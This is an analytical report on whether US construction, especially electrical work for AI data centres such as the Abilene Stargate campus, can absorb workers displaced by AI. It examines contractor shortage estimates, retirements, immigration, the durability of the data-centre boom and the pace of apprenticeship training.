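| Year | ABC's estimate a year ahead | ABC's estimate at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 342,000 | 501,000 |
| 2025 | 454,000 | 439,000 |
| 2026 | 499,000 | 349,000 |

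Within twelve months, the estimate for 2024 rose by nearly half and the estimate for 2026 fell by 30 per cent. Because training an electrician takes years, estimates that change this much within a year are a poor guide to how many people should start training.

The industry has never added nearly as many jobs as these headlines might suggest. In 2022, when openings were at a record high, it added 231,000. In 2025 it added almost none, and employment began and ended the year at about 8.3 million. The entire US economy gained only 181,000 jobs in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), less than half the number of workers ABC had said construction alone needed to recruit.

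The comparison is not quite fair to ABC, because a newcomer who replaces a retiree doesn't raise total employment. Construction gained 124,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). If about 175,000 people also retired and employers replaced them all, the industry took in about 300,000 newcomers, not far short of ABC's 349,000. By that count, ABC's estimate for 2026 was reasonable, and the industry found most of the workers it needed. "Must attract 349,000 workers" describes a year's recruitment, but readers can easily mistake it for a shortage of 349,000 workers.

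The need for extra workers seems to have disappeared in 2025 before it was met. ABC had expected spending to grow by a little under 3 per cent, but the industry slumped, and by October employers were advertising about half as many jobs as in 2023. A labour shortage can also end because there is less work to do. Basu had raised this possibility in Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 439,000 Workers in 2025* (2025), warning that rising labour costs would reduce the amount of work clients could afford.

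Pay is a better test, because employers who can't find workers at the going wage should offer more. Construction pay rose 4.3 per cent in the year to September 2026, faster than pay across the economy, according to Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). In AGC's survey, 55 per cent of firms said they had raised craft workers' base pay by more than the year before.

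That is good evidence that construction workers are somewhat harder to find than workers in general, but it is not evidence of an emergency, because pay was growing no faster in 2026 than in 2024, when it rose by 4.4 per cent. Average pay can also rise without anyone getting an increase if low-paid labourers leave the industry and better-paid electricians stay, and immigration enforcement may be having that effect. On the other hand, pay can rise rapidly in a few trades without moving the average much. Nearly half of the firms that reported on the effects of data-centre projects said the projects had increased pressure on wages.

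Unemployment gives a similar picture. The rate in construction was 3.6 per cent in October, compared with 4.1 per cent overall, though construction unemployment is usually lower in the warmer months than in winter. Roughly 310,000 construction workers were unemployed, or about 1.2 for each opening. The Economic Policy Institute's *No Sign of Labor Shortages in Construction* reports that home builders complained of a serious shortage after the 2008 financial crisis, when there were more than seven unemployed construction workers for each opening. The evidence for a shortage is much stronger now, but the earlier complaint shows that builders may report one in almost any conditions.

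Both associations have an interest in reporting a shortage. AGC uses its survey to ask Congress for more money for vocational education and for a temporary visa for construction workers. ABC also wants a new visa system, and its chapters run hundreds of apprenticeship programmes. Like the technology companies, contractors gain from extra workers whether or not there is a shortage. The "upward pressure on labor costs" that Basu warns of means higher pay for workers such as electricians. That doesn't make the associations' figures dishonest. ABC cut its own estimate for 2026 by 150,000, and AGC reported that fewer firms than a year earlier were complaining about unqualified applicants. But both groups choose what to measure, and neither has much reason to ask how many more workers contractors could hire if they paid 15 per cent more.

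### Retirement

Since most of the 2026 need is for replacements, the estimate depends on how many people retire. The Baker Institute's *Boost US Construction Workforce by Employing More Immigrant Labor* repeats a common claim that more than 40 per cent of the construction workforce will retire within a decade. With 8.3 million employees, that would be over 330,000 retirements a year.

The workforce is too young for 40 per cent of it to retire that soon. Ma reports that nearly a fifth of construction workers are over 55. If all of them retired within ten years, about 165,000 would leave each year, which is close to what ABC's model implies. To reach 40 per cent, many workers now in their forties and early fifties would also have to stop work before 65. Some will, because the work is hard on the body, but many will move into supervision or estimating, or run their own firms.

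The workforce has also been getting younger. In early 2023 ABC said that nearly one in four construction workers was older than 55, and a year later that slightly more than one in five was 55 or older. By January 2025 the median worker was under 42 for the first time since 2011, and Basu expected retirements to slow. AGC's economist, Ken Simonson, told Fortune that interest among younger generations was dwindling, but Construction Dive (2026) cites a finding by the home builders' association that people born between 1997 and 2012 are more likely to go into construction occupations. The growth in enrolment at vocational colleges supports the association's finding. If enrolment keeps growing, young people will take more of the retirees' places, leaving fewer for people changing career.

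Replacing retirees takes more than hiring the same number of people, because a new apprentice can't do the work of someone with thirty years' experience. An industry can have enough workers and still be short of electricians able to run a large job. Displaced office workers couldn't ease that shortage until they had many years of experience.

### Immigration enforcement

Immigrants made up 24.7 per cent of the construction workforce in 2022, and more than 31 per cent of workers in the construction trades, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Immigrant Share in Construction Highest on Record* (2023). The association counted 11.8 million workers, including the self-employed and people temporarily out of work, so about 2.9 million were immigrants. If one in twenty of those immigrants left, the industry would lose about 146,000 workers, or two-fifths of the additional workers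 ABC estimates it will need in 2026.

Enforcement also reduces new arrivals. The home builders found that construction had gained more than 90,000 immigrant workers in a single year, the most since the housing boom of 2005 and 2006. If that inflow stopped, contractors would have to find another 90,000 people a year to replace it. In January 2026, Basu called immigration policy a "wildcard" and said that the flow of undocumented workers into the country had fallen sharply in 2025, but nobody knew how many had left the workforce.

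In AGC's survey, 71 per cent of firms said they had felt no effect from immigration enforcement in the previous six months. Sixteen per cent said their subcontractors had lost workers, and 12 per cent said workers had left or stayed away because of raids or rumours of raids. The true shares of affected firms could be higher, because firms may be reluctant to admit, even in a survey, that they employ people without papers.

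Not every worker who leaves creates a vacancy. If a roofing crew leaves, the builder may postpone the house, and then the electrician and the plumber have less work too. A smaller population also needs fewer homes. Enforcement therefore reduces demand for some workers while increasing it for others. Basu saw both demand and supply falling in the August figures.

The vacancies are often for labourers, roofers and plasterers, not for the licensed electricians and plumbers that advocates of retraining have in mind. An office worker could start one of these jobs quickly, but the pay is lower and the work heavier than in the licensed trades. The vacancies also might not last, because ABC and AGC both want the government to admit more foreign workers. Workers on a new visa could fill the jobs within months, before an office worker retraining as an electrician had finished an apprenticeship.

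## How much of the demand comes from data centres, and how long can it last?

Data centres account for about 5 per cent of American construction spending and perhaps 4 per cent of construction jobs, but without them the industry would probably have shrunk in 2026. Projects already under way will keep crews busy through 2027, and some companies have plans that run to 2029. But construction workers move to other projects or lose their jobs when a building is finished, and data centres add construction jobs only while the pace of building is rising.

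### The size of the boom

In December 2026, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres had grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than they would have at the pace of construction overall. The figure was 212,000 when Lichtenberg first reported on it in June. For example, if the kinds of contractors who build data centres employed 1 million people in 2022 and construction overall then grew by 8 per cent, matching that pace would bring them to 1.08 million. If they actually employed 1.4 million now, the estimate would be 320,000.

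Lichtenberg points out that this kind of estimate is not a headcount. It compares employment in the exposed group with employment in the rest of construction, so it probably overstates how many extra people the industry has taken in. When a plumber leaves housebuilding for a data centre, the exposed group gains a job and the rest of construction loses one, which widens the gap between them even though nobody new has entered the industry. The estimate may also include work on factories and power stations, which use many of the same contractors.

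Spending gives a rough check on Goldman's figure. Data-centre construction was running at $105.2 billion a year in October 2026, according to *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). At ABC's ratio of 3,450 jobs per billion dollars, that would support about 363,000 jobs, which is reasonably close to Goldman's estimate.

Spending on data centre construction rose by 93.9 per cent in the year to October and has overtaken spending on ordinary offices, which was $45.9 billion. Obando (2026) reports in *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September* that ABC calculates an annualised growth rate of 217 per cent between May and September. At that pace spending would more than triple in a year, so growth will almost certainly slow at some point.

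Construction spending outside data centres is falling. The U.S. Census Bureau put total construction spending at an annual rate of $2,186 billion in September, 2.7 per cent (about $60 billion) less than a year earlier. Data-centre spending rose by more than $40 billion over the same period, so spending on everything else must have dropped by roughly $100 billion.

### Who is missing out

Only about one in eight of ABC's contractors has a contract to work on a data centre. *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (Obando, 2026) reports that the industry's backlog fell that month, and that Basu, ABC's economist, largely blamed worsening prospects for the other 88 per cent. Backlog is the work that contractors have agreed to do but not yet done, measured in months. *ABC Construction Backlog Falls to 8.1 Months in October* (Contractor, 2026) reports that it fell from 8.3 to 7.6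 months for firms without data-centre work and rose from 11.3 to 11.5 months for firms with it. A contractor with seven or eight months of work is not in trouble, but it has less reason to commit to an apprentice for several years.

The boom is also concentrated in certain places. *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (Associated General Contractors of America, 2026) reports that only about half of US metropolitan areas added construction jobs over the year. Houston gained the most and Atlanta lost the most. *Baton Rouge leads all US metros in construction job growth* (Lowe, 2026) reports that construction employment in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, grew by 22 per cent between June 2025 and June 2026, the fastest growth among 360 areas. A laid-off analyst in Atlanta would find a much weaker local market than the national figures suggest, and might have to move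 to benefit from the boom.

Data centres also take workers from other projects. Electricians in Abilene, Texas, have been leaving their employers for data-centre sites that pay at least three times as much, according to a CNBC report cited in Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). That is an extreme case, and some of the difference may reflect longer hours. The pay gap is smaller in *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where electricians with data-centre experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year, compared with a median of about $63,000 for all electricians.

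Hospitals and schools can rarely match such pay. Their builders can raise wages, wait for workers, or do without them. AGC economist Simonson described other projects as "being held back" in October, when factory spending fell (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*). High costs and weak demand are also holding projects back, so it isn't clear how many would go ahead if electricians were easier to find.

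This competition can help people new to the trade, because a small firm that loses an experienced electrician to a data centre may settle for a beginner. The risk is that the experienced electrician will want the old job back when the data centre is finished.

### One campus from start to finish

The best-documented large project is the Stargate campus in Abilene. The developer Crusoe built it, the software company Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. In *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the research group Epoch AI reconstructs the project's progress from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. It estimates that the eight buildings supply 824 megawatts (MW) of power to computers and cost $31.2 billion, including the chips.

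Land clearing for the first two buildings began at the end of May 2024. The first building was running 16 months later, by late September 2025. More buildings followed in pairs, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were ready around the start of November 2026. The whole campus therefore took about 29 months.

CSIS describes what each trade does on such a site:

| Stage | Work | Main trades |
|---|---|---|
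| Ground and foundations | Grading, trenching, pouring concrete | Equipment operators, labourers, concrete finishers |
| Structure | Raising the frame, lifting in heavy equipment | Steelworkers, welders, crane operators |
| Fit-out | Wiring, power distribution, cooling pipes | Electricians, pipefitters, HVAC technicians |
| Operation | Running and repairing the site | Technicians, maintenance workers, power-plant operators |

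The buildings were at different stages, so a crew could finish its part of one and start on the next. Steelworkers still ran out of work well before electricians. By November 2025 the frame of the eighth building was complete, but only the first building was fully running, and electricians had about another year of fit-out left.

In January 2025 Crusoe had just over 1,000 construction workers at its site in Abilene, Texas, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Ten months later the company said 7,000 electricians and other builders came to the site every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Construction Owners puts the workforce at about 6,000 and the expected permanent staff at about 300.

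So the campus will employ about one person for every twenty who were building it at the peak of construction. This is typical of large data centres, which often need thousands of workers to build but only dozens to a few hundred to run, according to *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026). Ten more campuses like Abilene would need about 3,000 permanent staff in total, and many of those jobs would go to computer technicians instead of tradespeople.

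Many of the builders came from elsewhere. *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that the electrical contractor Rosendin had up to 1,800 craft workers in Abilene and drew people from 37 states for its West Texas sites. Travelling crews suit a contractor in a hurry because they arrive trained. They also need housing, and *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reports that the building work has brought a housing crisis to Abilene. A local beginner may therefore face higher rent before earning a tradesperson's wage.

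When one campus is finished, its builders can sometimes move to another nearby. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* describes a further 672 MW for Microsoft next to the Abilene campus, due at the end of 2027. Oracle and OpenAI have a 1,400 MW site under construction about 20 km away, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. An electrician who came to Abilene in 2024 could plausibly work within commuting distance for four years or more. But that depends on companies starting new campuses as fast as they finish old ones.

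### How many electricians does a megawatt need?

People who forecast demand for electricians often multiply planned data-centre capacity by about 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, or nine-tenths of a year's work for one person. CSIS produced this figure without measuring it on any building site.

CSIS assumed that each megawatt of data centre capacity takes 5 person-years of construction work. It divided those years among occupations using official data on the mix of workers at firms that put up non-residential buildings. It assigned electricians about 18 per cent, or 0.9 person-years per megawatt, which is 1,800 hours at 2,000 hours a year. The report gives no source for the 5 person-years, although the rest of the calculation depends on it.

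CSIS also says the figure is far higher than for an ordinary office, at 200 to 400 hours per megawatt, because AI data centres need precise wiring and backup systems. That may well be true, but the calculation cannot show it, because its occupational shares come from all kinds of non-residential building. The shares would be the same if data centres were no harder to wire than warehouses.

Abilene provides a partial check on the figure of 1,800 hours per megawatt. At that rate, its 824 MW would take about 1.5 million electrician-hours, or 740 person-years. That averages about 330 electricians over the 27 months from July 2024, when Rosendin started work. Rosendin's workforce peaked at 1,800 people. If it averaged even half its peak, the job took nearly 5,000 hours per megawatt, even though the company prefabricated 60 per cent of the electrical equipment off site.

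This comparison is also rough, because not everyone on an electrical contractor's crew is an electrician and some of Rosendin's people were probably working on the expansion. Still, CSIS's number looks too low for Abilene, perhaps by half or more.

Estimates of the total workforce vary even more. The consultancy Chmura cites a study that found a peak of 0.7 to 2 construction workers per megawatt, with each building taking 18 to 36 months. Abilene had about 8.5 per megawatt at its peak, though some of them were building its power plant or starting the next phase. Speed explains part of the difference. Rosendin's president, Justin Tinoco, told Bernstein that the team was building three or four times faster than anyone else. Doing the same work in a third of the time takes about three times as many people, so a faster project employs more workers at its peak but releases them sooner.

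Forecasts based on a single ratio are therefore unreliable. A planner who used 1,800 hours for a campus like Abilene would train too few electricians, and one who based national forecasts on Abilene's peak workforce would train far too many.

### Why steady building adds no jobs

Construction employment depends on how much companies build each year, not on how many data centres exist. Electricians who finish one data centre can wire the next, so if companies keep building ten a year, they need roughly the same number of electricians each year. Hospitals differ because they need nurses for as long as they are open, so each new hospital adds to the total number of nurses needed.

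The effect on hiring is easy to miss while spending is rising. The example below starts near actual spending in late 2025 and uses ABC's ratio of 3,450 jobs per billion dollars.

| Year | Annual spending | Jobs supported | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 billion | 172,500 | – |
| 2 | $100 billion | 345,000 | +172,500 |
| 3 | $100 billion | 345,000 | 0 |
| 4 | $80 billion | 276,000 | −69,000 |

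The boom continues in year 3, when companies spend as much as in the record year before, but contractors hire only to replace people who leave. In year 4, spending is still 60 per cent higher than in year 1, yet 69,000 people have lost their jobs.

Spending actually rose by about $51 billion in the year to October 2026, enough for roughly 176,000 jobs at ABC's ratio. To create as many again, spending would have to reach about $156 billion by October 2027. If it stayed at the 2026 level, which would be very high by any past standard, it would create no new jobs. Economists call this effect the accelerator. The number of new jobs depends on how much spending grows, so jobs can begin to disappear while spending is still near its peak.

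The example simplifies in two ways. Rising prices mean that a billion dollars buys less work each year, so steady spending in dollars would support slightly fewer jobs over time. And if contractors have been short of workers, they might keep hiring for a while after spending levels off. Even so, a gain of 319,000 jobs over four years is no reason to assume that the next four will add another 319,000.

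### The precedent of the housing bust

Construction went through a much larger version of this after 2006. American builders started about 2.1 million homes in 2005 and about 550,000 in 2009. The country still had nearly all the homes it had built during the boom, but it needed far fewer people to build new ones.

According to government payroll figures, construction employment fell from a peak of about 7.7 million in 2006 to roughly 5.5 million by early 2011, a loss of nearly three in ten jobs. In February 2010, the unemployment rate among construction workers reached 27 per cent. The economy as a whole had regained its lost jobs by 2014, but construction employment did not pass its 2006 peak until 2022, 16 years later.

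Apprentices were particularly vulnerable. Most of an apprenticeship is paid work, so a contractor with no work cannot provide the hours an apprentice needs to qualify. The number of registered apprentices in the United States fell after 2008 and was still below its earlier level in 2013. Someone who might have started in 2009 would now have more than a decade of experience as a qualified electrician, and contractors are short of such people. The bust therefore probably contributed to the later shortage of skilled workers.

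A data-centre bust would shrink construction as a whole much less than the housing bust did. Even if all the jobs in Goldman's estimate disappeared, construction would lose about 4 per cent of its workforce. Homes made up a far larger share of construction in 2006 than data centres do now, and the fall in house prices set off a financial crisis that stopped other building too.

Electricians would be hit much harder than average. If 18 per cent of the 319,000 are electricians, as in CSIS's calculation, data-centre building employs about 57,000 electricians. If the share is closer to Rosendin's share of the Abilene workforce, which is at least a quarter, the number is about 80,000. That would be 7 to 10 per cent of all American electricians. A collapse in data-centre building could therefore eliminate about as many electrician jobs within a year or two as the occupation is officially projected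 to add in ten.

Electricians who lost data-centre work would be more experienced than anyone who had just retrained. Tinoco estimates that nearly 70 per cent of Rosendin's work is related to data centres. If a firm like that lost half of its data-centre work, its most senior electricians would compete with newly qualified former accountants for electrical jobs in hospitals, offices and factories.

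### How long the boom could last

Companies have planned many more data centres. Epoch AI expects the seven US Stargate sites together to exceed 9 gigawatts (GW) by 2029, more than ten times the capacity of the original Abilene campus. Work was under way at all seven. In Texas alone, data centres worth $89.5 billion are under construction, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. Much of this work is fairly secure, because companies rarely abandon a half-finished building once they have ordered the chips for it.

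Plans for later years are easier to cancel. Basu, quoted by Peck, forecast that approved projects would sustain the growth for "the next few quarters". He represents contractors and has no obvious reason to be gloomy about their prospects. But delays in obtaining equipment and grid connections might prolong the work by spreading the same projects over more years.

CSIS considers three possible lengths for the boom, as tests of its model rather than predictions. In the shortest, modelled on the dot-com bubble, investment peaks in 2025 and the country needs about 63,000 skilled workers beyond normal growth. That scenario is already out of date, because spending nearly doubled the following year. In the middle one, which resembles the spread of personal computers, growth is rapid until 2028 and the country needs more than 100,000 extra workers. In the longest, AI becomes as fundamental as electricity,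 heavy investment continues beyond 2030, and the country needs more than 140,000.

Only the longest scenario clearly suits someone new to the trade. Electricians' apprenticeships take four or five years, so a person who began in early 2027 would qualify in 2031 or 2032. Apprentices earn wages and can benefit from the boom while they train, but in the middle scenario the best-paid years would be over before they qualified.

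Building power supply for data centres could extend the demand for workers. The consultancy Deloitte expects data centres' demand for electricity to grow from 47 GW in 2025 to more than 176 GW by 2035, an average increase of about 13 GW a year. CSIS assumes that a megawatt of new generating capacity takes 6 person-years to build, slightly more than a megawatt of data centre capacity. New transmission lines need far less labour, at 0.05 person-years per megawatt.

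With those ratios, building 13 GW a year would take about 65,000 people for the data centres and, if every megawatt needed new generation, another 78,000 for power plants. That makes 143,000 steady jobs, less than half of Goldman's estimate for 2026. CSIS's ratios may be too low, as Abilene's workforce suggests, or companies may already be building faster than Deloitte's ten-year average. Either way, data centres could use nearly four times as much electricity by 2035 without needing more builders than they do now.

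Maintenance and refits are a better source of lasting work than new construction. Equipment racks in older data centres drew 5 to 10 kilowatts each, according to CSIS, while AI racks draw 40 to 50. Converting an older data centre for AI can require new power distribution and liquid cooling, which gives electricians and pipefitters work in existing buildings. CSIS also expects AI data centres to replace their equipment much more often than traditional ones. This work will grow as more data centres are built, and it will continue even if construction stops. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many people it will employ, but it should need fewer trades than new construction because it involves no land clearing, foundations or steel framing.

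Political opposition, however, could shorten the demand. In the November 2026 elections, voters opposed data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to J.P. Morgan figures cited in Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. There is also a new moratorium on data-centre approvals in Texas. Such measures mostly affect projects that have not started, so they would affect jobs only after the present campuses are finished. Developers may move some of the work to more welcoming places, but local apprentices can't always move with it.

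A more hopeful argument is that the data-centre boom and the displacement of office workers will tend to rise and fall together, so the trades would have the most openings when the most displaced workers needed them. If AI becomes good enough to replace millions of people, companies will want more computers to run it, and construction will stay busy. If AI falls short, data-centre work will dwindle, but fewer office workers will need new jobs.

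Timing weakens that argument. Companies build data centres before they use them to replace workers. Cameron reports that Goldman's economists expect little change in the labour market during 2027, with AI displacing more workers in later years, when data-centre work is least certain. Goldman also expects displacement to speed up in recessions, when investors are least willing to pay for new buildings.

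## How long does it take to train a tradesperson, and can training expand quickly?

Training an electrician takes four or five years in the United States, so doubling the number of new apprentices in 2027 would add almost no qualified electricians before 2031. Only about half of those who start a construction apprenticeship finish it. Training can expand, but an apprenticeship is a paid job, and employers create those jobs only when they expect to have work.

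### From application to licence

The standard way into the electrical trade is a registered apprenticeship, a government-approved programme that combines paid work under supervision with classes. Applicants to a union programme typically need a high-school diploma and a pass in algebra, then take an aptitude test in maths and reading and have an interview. The programme ranks the successful applicants and calls them from the top of the list as contractors need people, so they can wait months to start. In many non-union programmes, applicants must first find a contractor willing to employ them.

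Federal standards recommend at least 144 hours of classes for every 2,000 hours of work, roughly a year of full-time work, according to *Written Statement of Natasha Sherwood* (Sherwood, 2026), testimony to Congress for a trade association of mostly non-union electrical firms. The association's programmes last four years and include about 8,000 hours of work and 576 hours of classes. Many union programmes last five years.

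Apprentices earn a rising share of the pay of a journey-level worker, someone who has finished training and may work without supervision. The share often starts at 40 to 50 per cent. In the example below, pay starts at half of the $63,190 median for electricians and rises by a tenth of that median each year.

| Year | Share of full pay | Annual pay | Total hours worked by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
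| 1 | 50% | $31,600 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 60% | $37,900 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 70% | $44,200 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 80% | $50,600 | 8,000 |

The last step in most states is a licence. Texas, for example, requires electricians to work 8,000 hours under a master electrician and pass an exam based on the National Electrical Code, the country's standard safety rules for wiring. Illinois and New York leave licensing to local governments. Running an electrical business usually requires another licence and more years of experience.

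### Quicker ways in

Some jobs on the same building sites take far less preparation. A construction labourer can start within days, after a short safety course. Learning to join and test fibre-optic cable takes a few days to a few weeks. A college certificate in heating and cooling takes six months to two years. Federal law also requires anyone who handles refrigerants to pass a test. A new heating and cooling technician still needs several years of practice to diagnose faults alone.

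Meta's academy trains people with no experience in five weeks and guarantees them a job building data centres, according to Roll Call's *Electricians and plumbers will power the AI race* (2026). The article is an opinion piece by Kent Conrad, a former senator who advises a group that Meta supports. He writes that the course teaches a skilled trade, but five weeks is about 200 hours, or just over 2 per cent of an electrician's training, which is too short for anyone to become an electrician. The guaranteed job could still matter a great deal to a household living on savings.

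Short courses mostly don't lead to the jobs contractors find hardest to fill. In *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026), Macrina Wilkins of the contractors' association AGC says electricians are the hardest construction workers to hire, followed by HVAC technicians, pipefitters and welders. She adds that an electrical apprenticeship takes longer than a single building project, so training new electricians can't fix a shortage on a project the contractor has already won.

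### How many people are in training

The United States had 714,000 active apprentices across all industries in August 2026, up from 679,000 in April 2025, according to Work Shift's *1M Apprentices, Two Years to Go*. Most of the growth in the year to September 2025 came from fewer people leaving early. The number of new apprentices fell that year for the first time since the pandemic, and by June 2026 it was down again. Current interest in the trades has therefore not yet increased the number of people starting apprenticeships.

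About 300,000 people start an apprenticeship each year, according to *Reaching the Goal of One Million Apprenticeships* (2026) by JFF, a workforce non-profit. Roughly 120,000 complete one, and 150,000 to 160,000 drop out. Construction occupations account for 46.8 per cent of active apprentices. If they had the same share of starts and dropouts, about 140,000 people would start a construction apprenticeship each year and 70,000 to 75,000 would drop out. The real numbers are probably somewhat lower, because construction programmes last longer than most.

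The U.S. Department of Labor's *Construction* (2026) gives a higher figure of 480,399 construction apprentices "served" in 2025. That total appears to include people who finished or quit during the year, so it overstates the number in training at any one time. The department says the total rose 28 per cent over five years, but its own chart shows a 56 per cent rise since 2021.

The contractors' association ABC estimates the number of construction apprentices each year, allowing for states that do not report fully.

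| Fiscal year | Apprentices | Completions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 250,000 | 40,000–45,000 | Walls & Ceilings |
| 2024 | 290,000 | Under 40,000 | BusinessWest |
| 2025 | 324,000 | 40,000 | Construction Executive |

Apprenticeship enrolment rose by 30 per cent in two years while completions stayed flat, mainly because most people who finished in 2025 had started in 2021 or earlier. Completions should rise towards the end of the decade if the newer apprentices stay. The enrolment and completion figures come from Walls & Ceilings' *Government-Registered Apprenticeship Programs Not Meeting Construction Needs*, BusinessWest, and Construction Executive's *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Program Enrollment Up 60%, Growing Faster Than Unions*.

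Sherwood told Congress that the system produces only 10 to 13 per cent of the journey-level workers construction needs. She compared completions with ABC's estimate that the industry must attract 349,000 workers in 2026, but many of those would be labourers, who need no apprenticeship. She also said the country needs 80,000 "net new" electricians a year, but most of the openings in the government projections she cited are to replace people who leave.

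Many tradespeople also learn informally from an employer. Ford's Alliance for America's Skilled Trades found that colleges and registered apprenticeships meet 55 per cent of the need for new workers, according to The 74's *Despite rise of AI, more skilled trades training needed, industry leaders say* (2026). People who learned informally fill some of the remaining 45 per cent, and the rest is a shortfall.

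### How many finish, and why others leave

The official completion rate for all registered apprenticeships is 46.5 per cent, Work Shift reports. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Registered Apprenticeship Program Completion Rates* (2026), the official rate excludes anyone who quits during the probationary period, so the share of all starters who finish must be lower.

*Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States*, by Srikanth, Baker and colleagues, is the most detailed study for construction. It uses federal records of 335,212 apprentices who started between January 2013 and June 2023. By the end of that period, 24.8 per cent had completed their programmes, 40.1 per cent had dropped out and 35.0 per cent were still training.

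The study's summary gives the completion rate as "only around 25%", which is misleading because it counts everyone still in training as a failure. Excluding those people raises the rate to 38 per cent, but that is still too low because apprentices can quit in the first month but need several years to finish.

The yearly dropout rates give a better estimate. About 20 per cent of apprentices left in their first year, 14 per cent of the remainder in their second, and 10, 8 and 6 per cent in the next three years. At these rates, about 69 of every 100 people who start remain after two years, 57 after four and 54 after five. The Alliance's estimate for people who begin trade training is almost the same, at 55 per cent. In Australia, 57.7 per cent of construction apprentices who started in 2018 finished within six years, according to INCLEAN's *Trade completion rates strengthen; non-trade results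 soften* (2026).

Dropout rates vary widely by trade. By the end of the American study, 58.5 per cent of roofing apprentices had dropped out, compared with 36.5 per cent of electrical apprentices, 33.5 per cent of plumbing apprentices and 20.3 per cent of apprentice lift installers. Apprentices seem more likely to stay in the trades that are hardest to enter, perhaps because those trades pay more.

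Almost none of the apprentices in the study resembled displaced office workers, since only 2,084 of them, or 0.6 per cent, had a bachelor's degree. After adjusting for other differences, Srikanth and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between these degree-holders and high-school graduates. But 78 per cent of the degree-holders were still in training, so it was too early to tell how many would finish.

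Apprentices in non-union programmes had 77 per cent higher odds of dropping out in a given year than those in union programmes. *The Hazards of Training* (Bilginsoy, 2003) found a similar gap in older data. Union programmes may support apprentices better, but they may also choose people who are more likely to stay. The odds of dropping out were 41 per cent higher for Black apprentices than for white ones and 11 per cent higher for women than for men. Srikanth and colleagues cite other research that points to discrimination, harassment and the difficulty of combining site work with family duties.

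Trainees also leave for more mundane reasons. JFF reports that people who quit most often mention transport, childcare and the cost of tools, and it considers the first six months the riskiest period. Ford's Jim Farley also blames a lack of childcare and transport, and the Alliance found that some people leave because their training, unlike an apprenticeship, is unpaid. In Australia, *How reasons for not completing apprenticeships and traineeships change with duration* (Karmel and Mlotkowski, 2010) found that bad conditions and unsympathetic bosses drove people out early, while the wish for different or better-paid work mattered throughout.

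### What doubling the intake would do

A rough calculation for electricians shows how slowly extra training adds qualified workers. The official projection, in which 75,900 new jobs amount to 9 per cent growth, implies that there are now about 840,000 electricians. About 135,000 of them are apprentices, according to Sherwood, which leaves roughly 700,000 at journey level. The calculation also assumes that:

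- 40,000 people start an electrical apprenticeship each January, which is consistent with 135,000 apprentices staying a little over three years on average;
- training takes four years and 55 per cent of starters finish;
- 14,000 journey-level electricians, or 2 per cent, retire each year;
- other departures are balanced by people who learn the trade outside registered programmes.

With the present intake, 22,000 people would qualify each year and 14,000 would retire, so the number of journey-level electricians would grow by 8,000 a year. This is close to the official projection of 7,600 new jobs. Now suppose the intake doubles to 80,000 in January 2027 and stays there.

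| Time since the increase | Journey-level electricians, present intake | Journey-level electricians, doubled intake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 708,000 | 708,000 | 0 |
| 5 years | 740,000 | 784,000 | 44,000 |
| 10 years | 780,000 | 934,000 | 154,000 |

After five years, only two of the larger groups have finished training. If it took five years instead of four, only one would have finished, and the difference would be 22,000.

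The present-intake column is probably too high in the early years, because fewer people started apprenticeships in 2021 than start now. Electricians made up a third of the people who completed apprenticeships in Srikanth and colleagues' data, and a third of 2025's construction completions would be about 13,000, not 22,000. This doesn't affect the difference between the two columns.

Apprentices are useful long before they qualify. A third-year apprentice can do much of an electrician's routine work, so contractors would gain capacity within a year or two. But they would still lack people who can work alone or run a job.

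By the tenth year there could be too many electricians rather than too few. There would be 234,000 more journey-level electricians than today, about three times the number of jobs the government expects the occupation to add. Unless demand grew much faster than projected, many would struggle to find electrical work at the going wage. Those deciding how many apprentices to take on in 2027 cannot know how many electricians the country will need in 2036.

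Even this large expansion would create only 40,000 extra training places a year, and nearly half of the trainees would drop out. If displaced workers took all the extra places, there would be places for 40 per cent of the people who lose their jobs in the low scenario of 100,000 a year, 8 per cent in the middle scenario and 2 per cent in the high one.

Keeping more apprentices would bring results sooner. If 65 per cent of apprentices finished instead of 55, the present intake would produce another 4,000 electricians a year, and some of the gain would come from people already halfway through their training.

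### What holds the intake down

Doubling the intake would require about 115,000 extra apprentice jobs once all four years of training were full. That is about 1.5 times the number of new electrician jobs projected for the whole decade. Few contractors would create these apprentice jobs unless they were confident of having work for the next four years.

Apprenticeships therefore tend to grow when the economy does. The St. Louis Fed's *Exploring Apprenticeship Growth during the Past Two Economic Expansions* (2026) describes large increases in nearby states after the recessions of 2008 and 2020, especially in construction and health care. Deborah Kobes of the Urban Institute, a think tank, told Work Shift that employers who cut back on entry-level hiring usually take on fewer apprentices too. Bilginsoy found that apprentices also take longer to qualify in a recession. If displacement speeds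 up in recessions, as Goldman expects, there will be fewer training places when more people want them.

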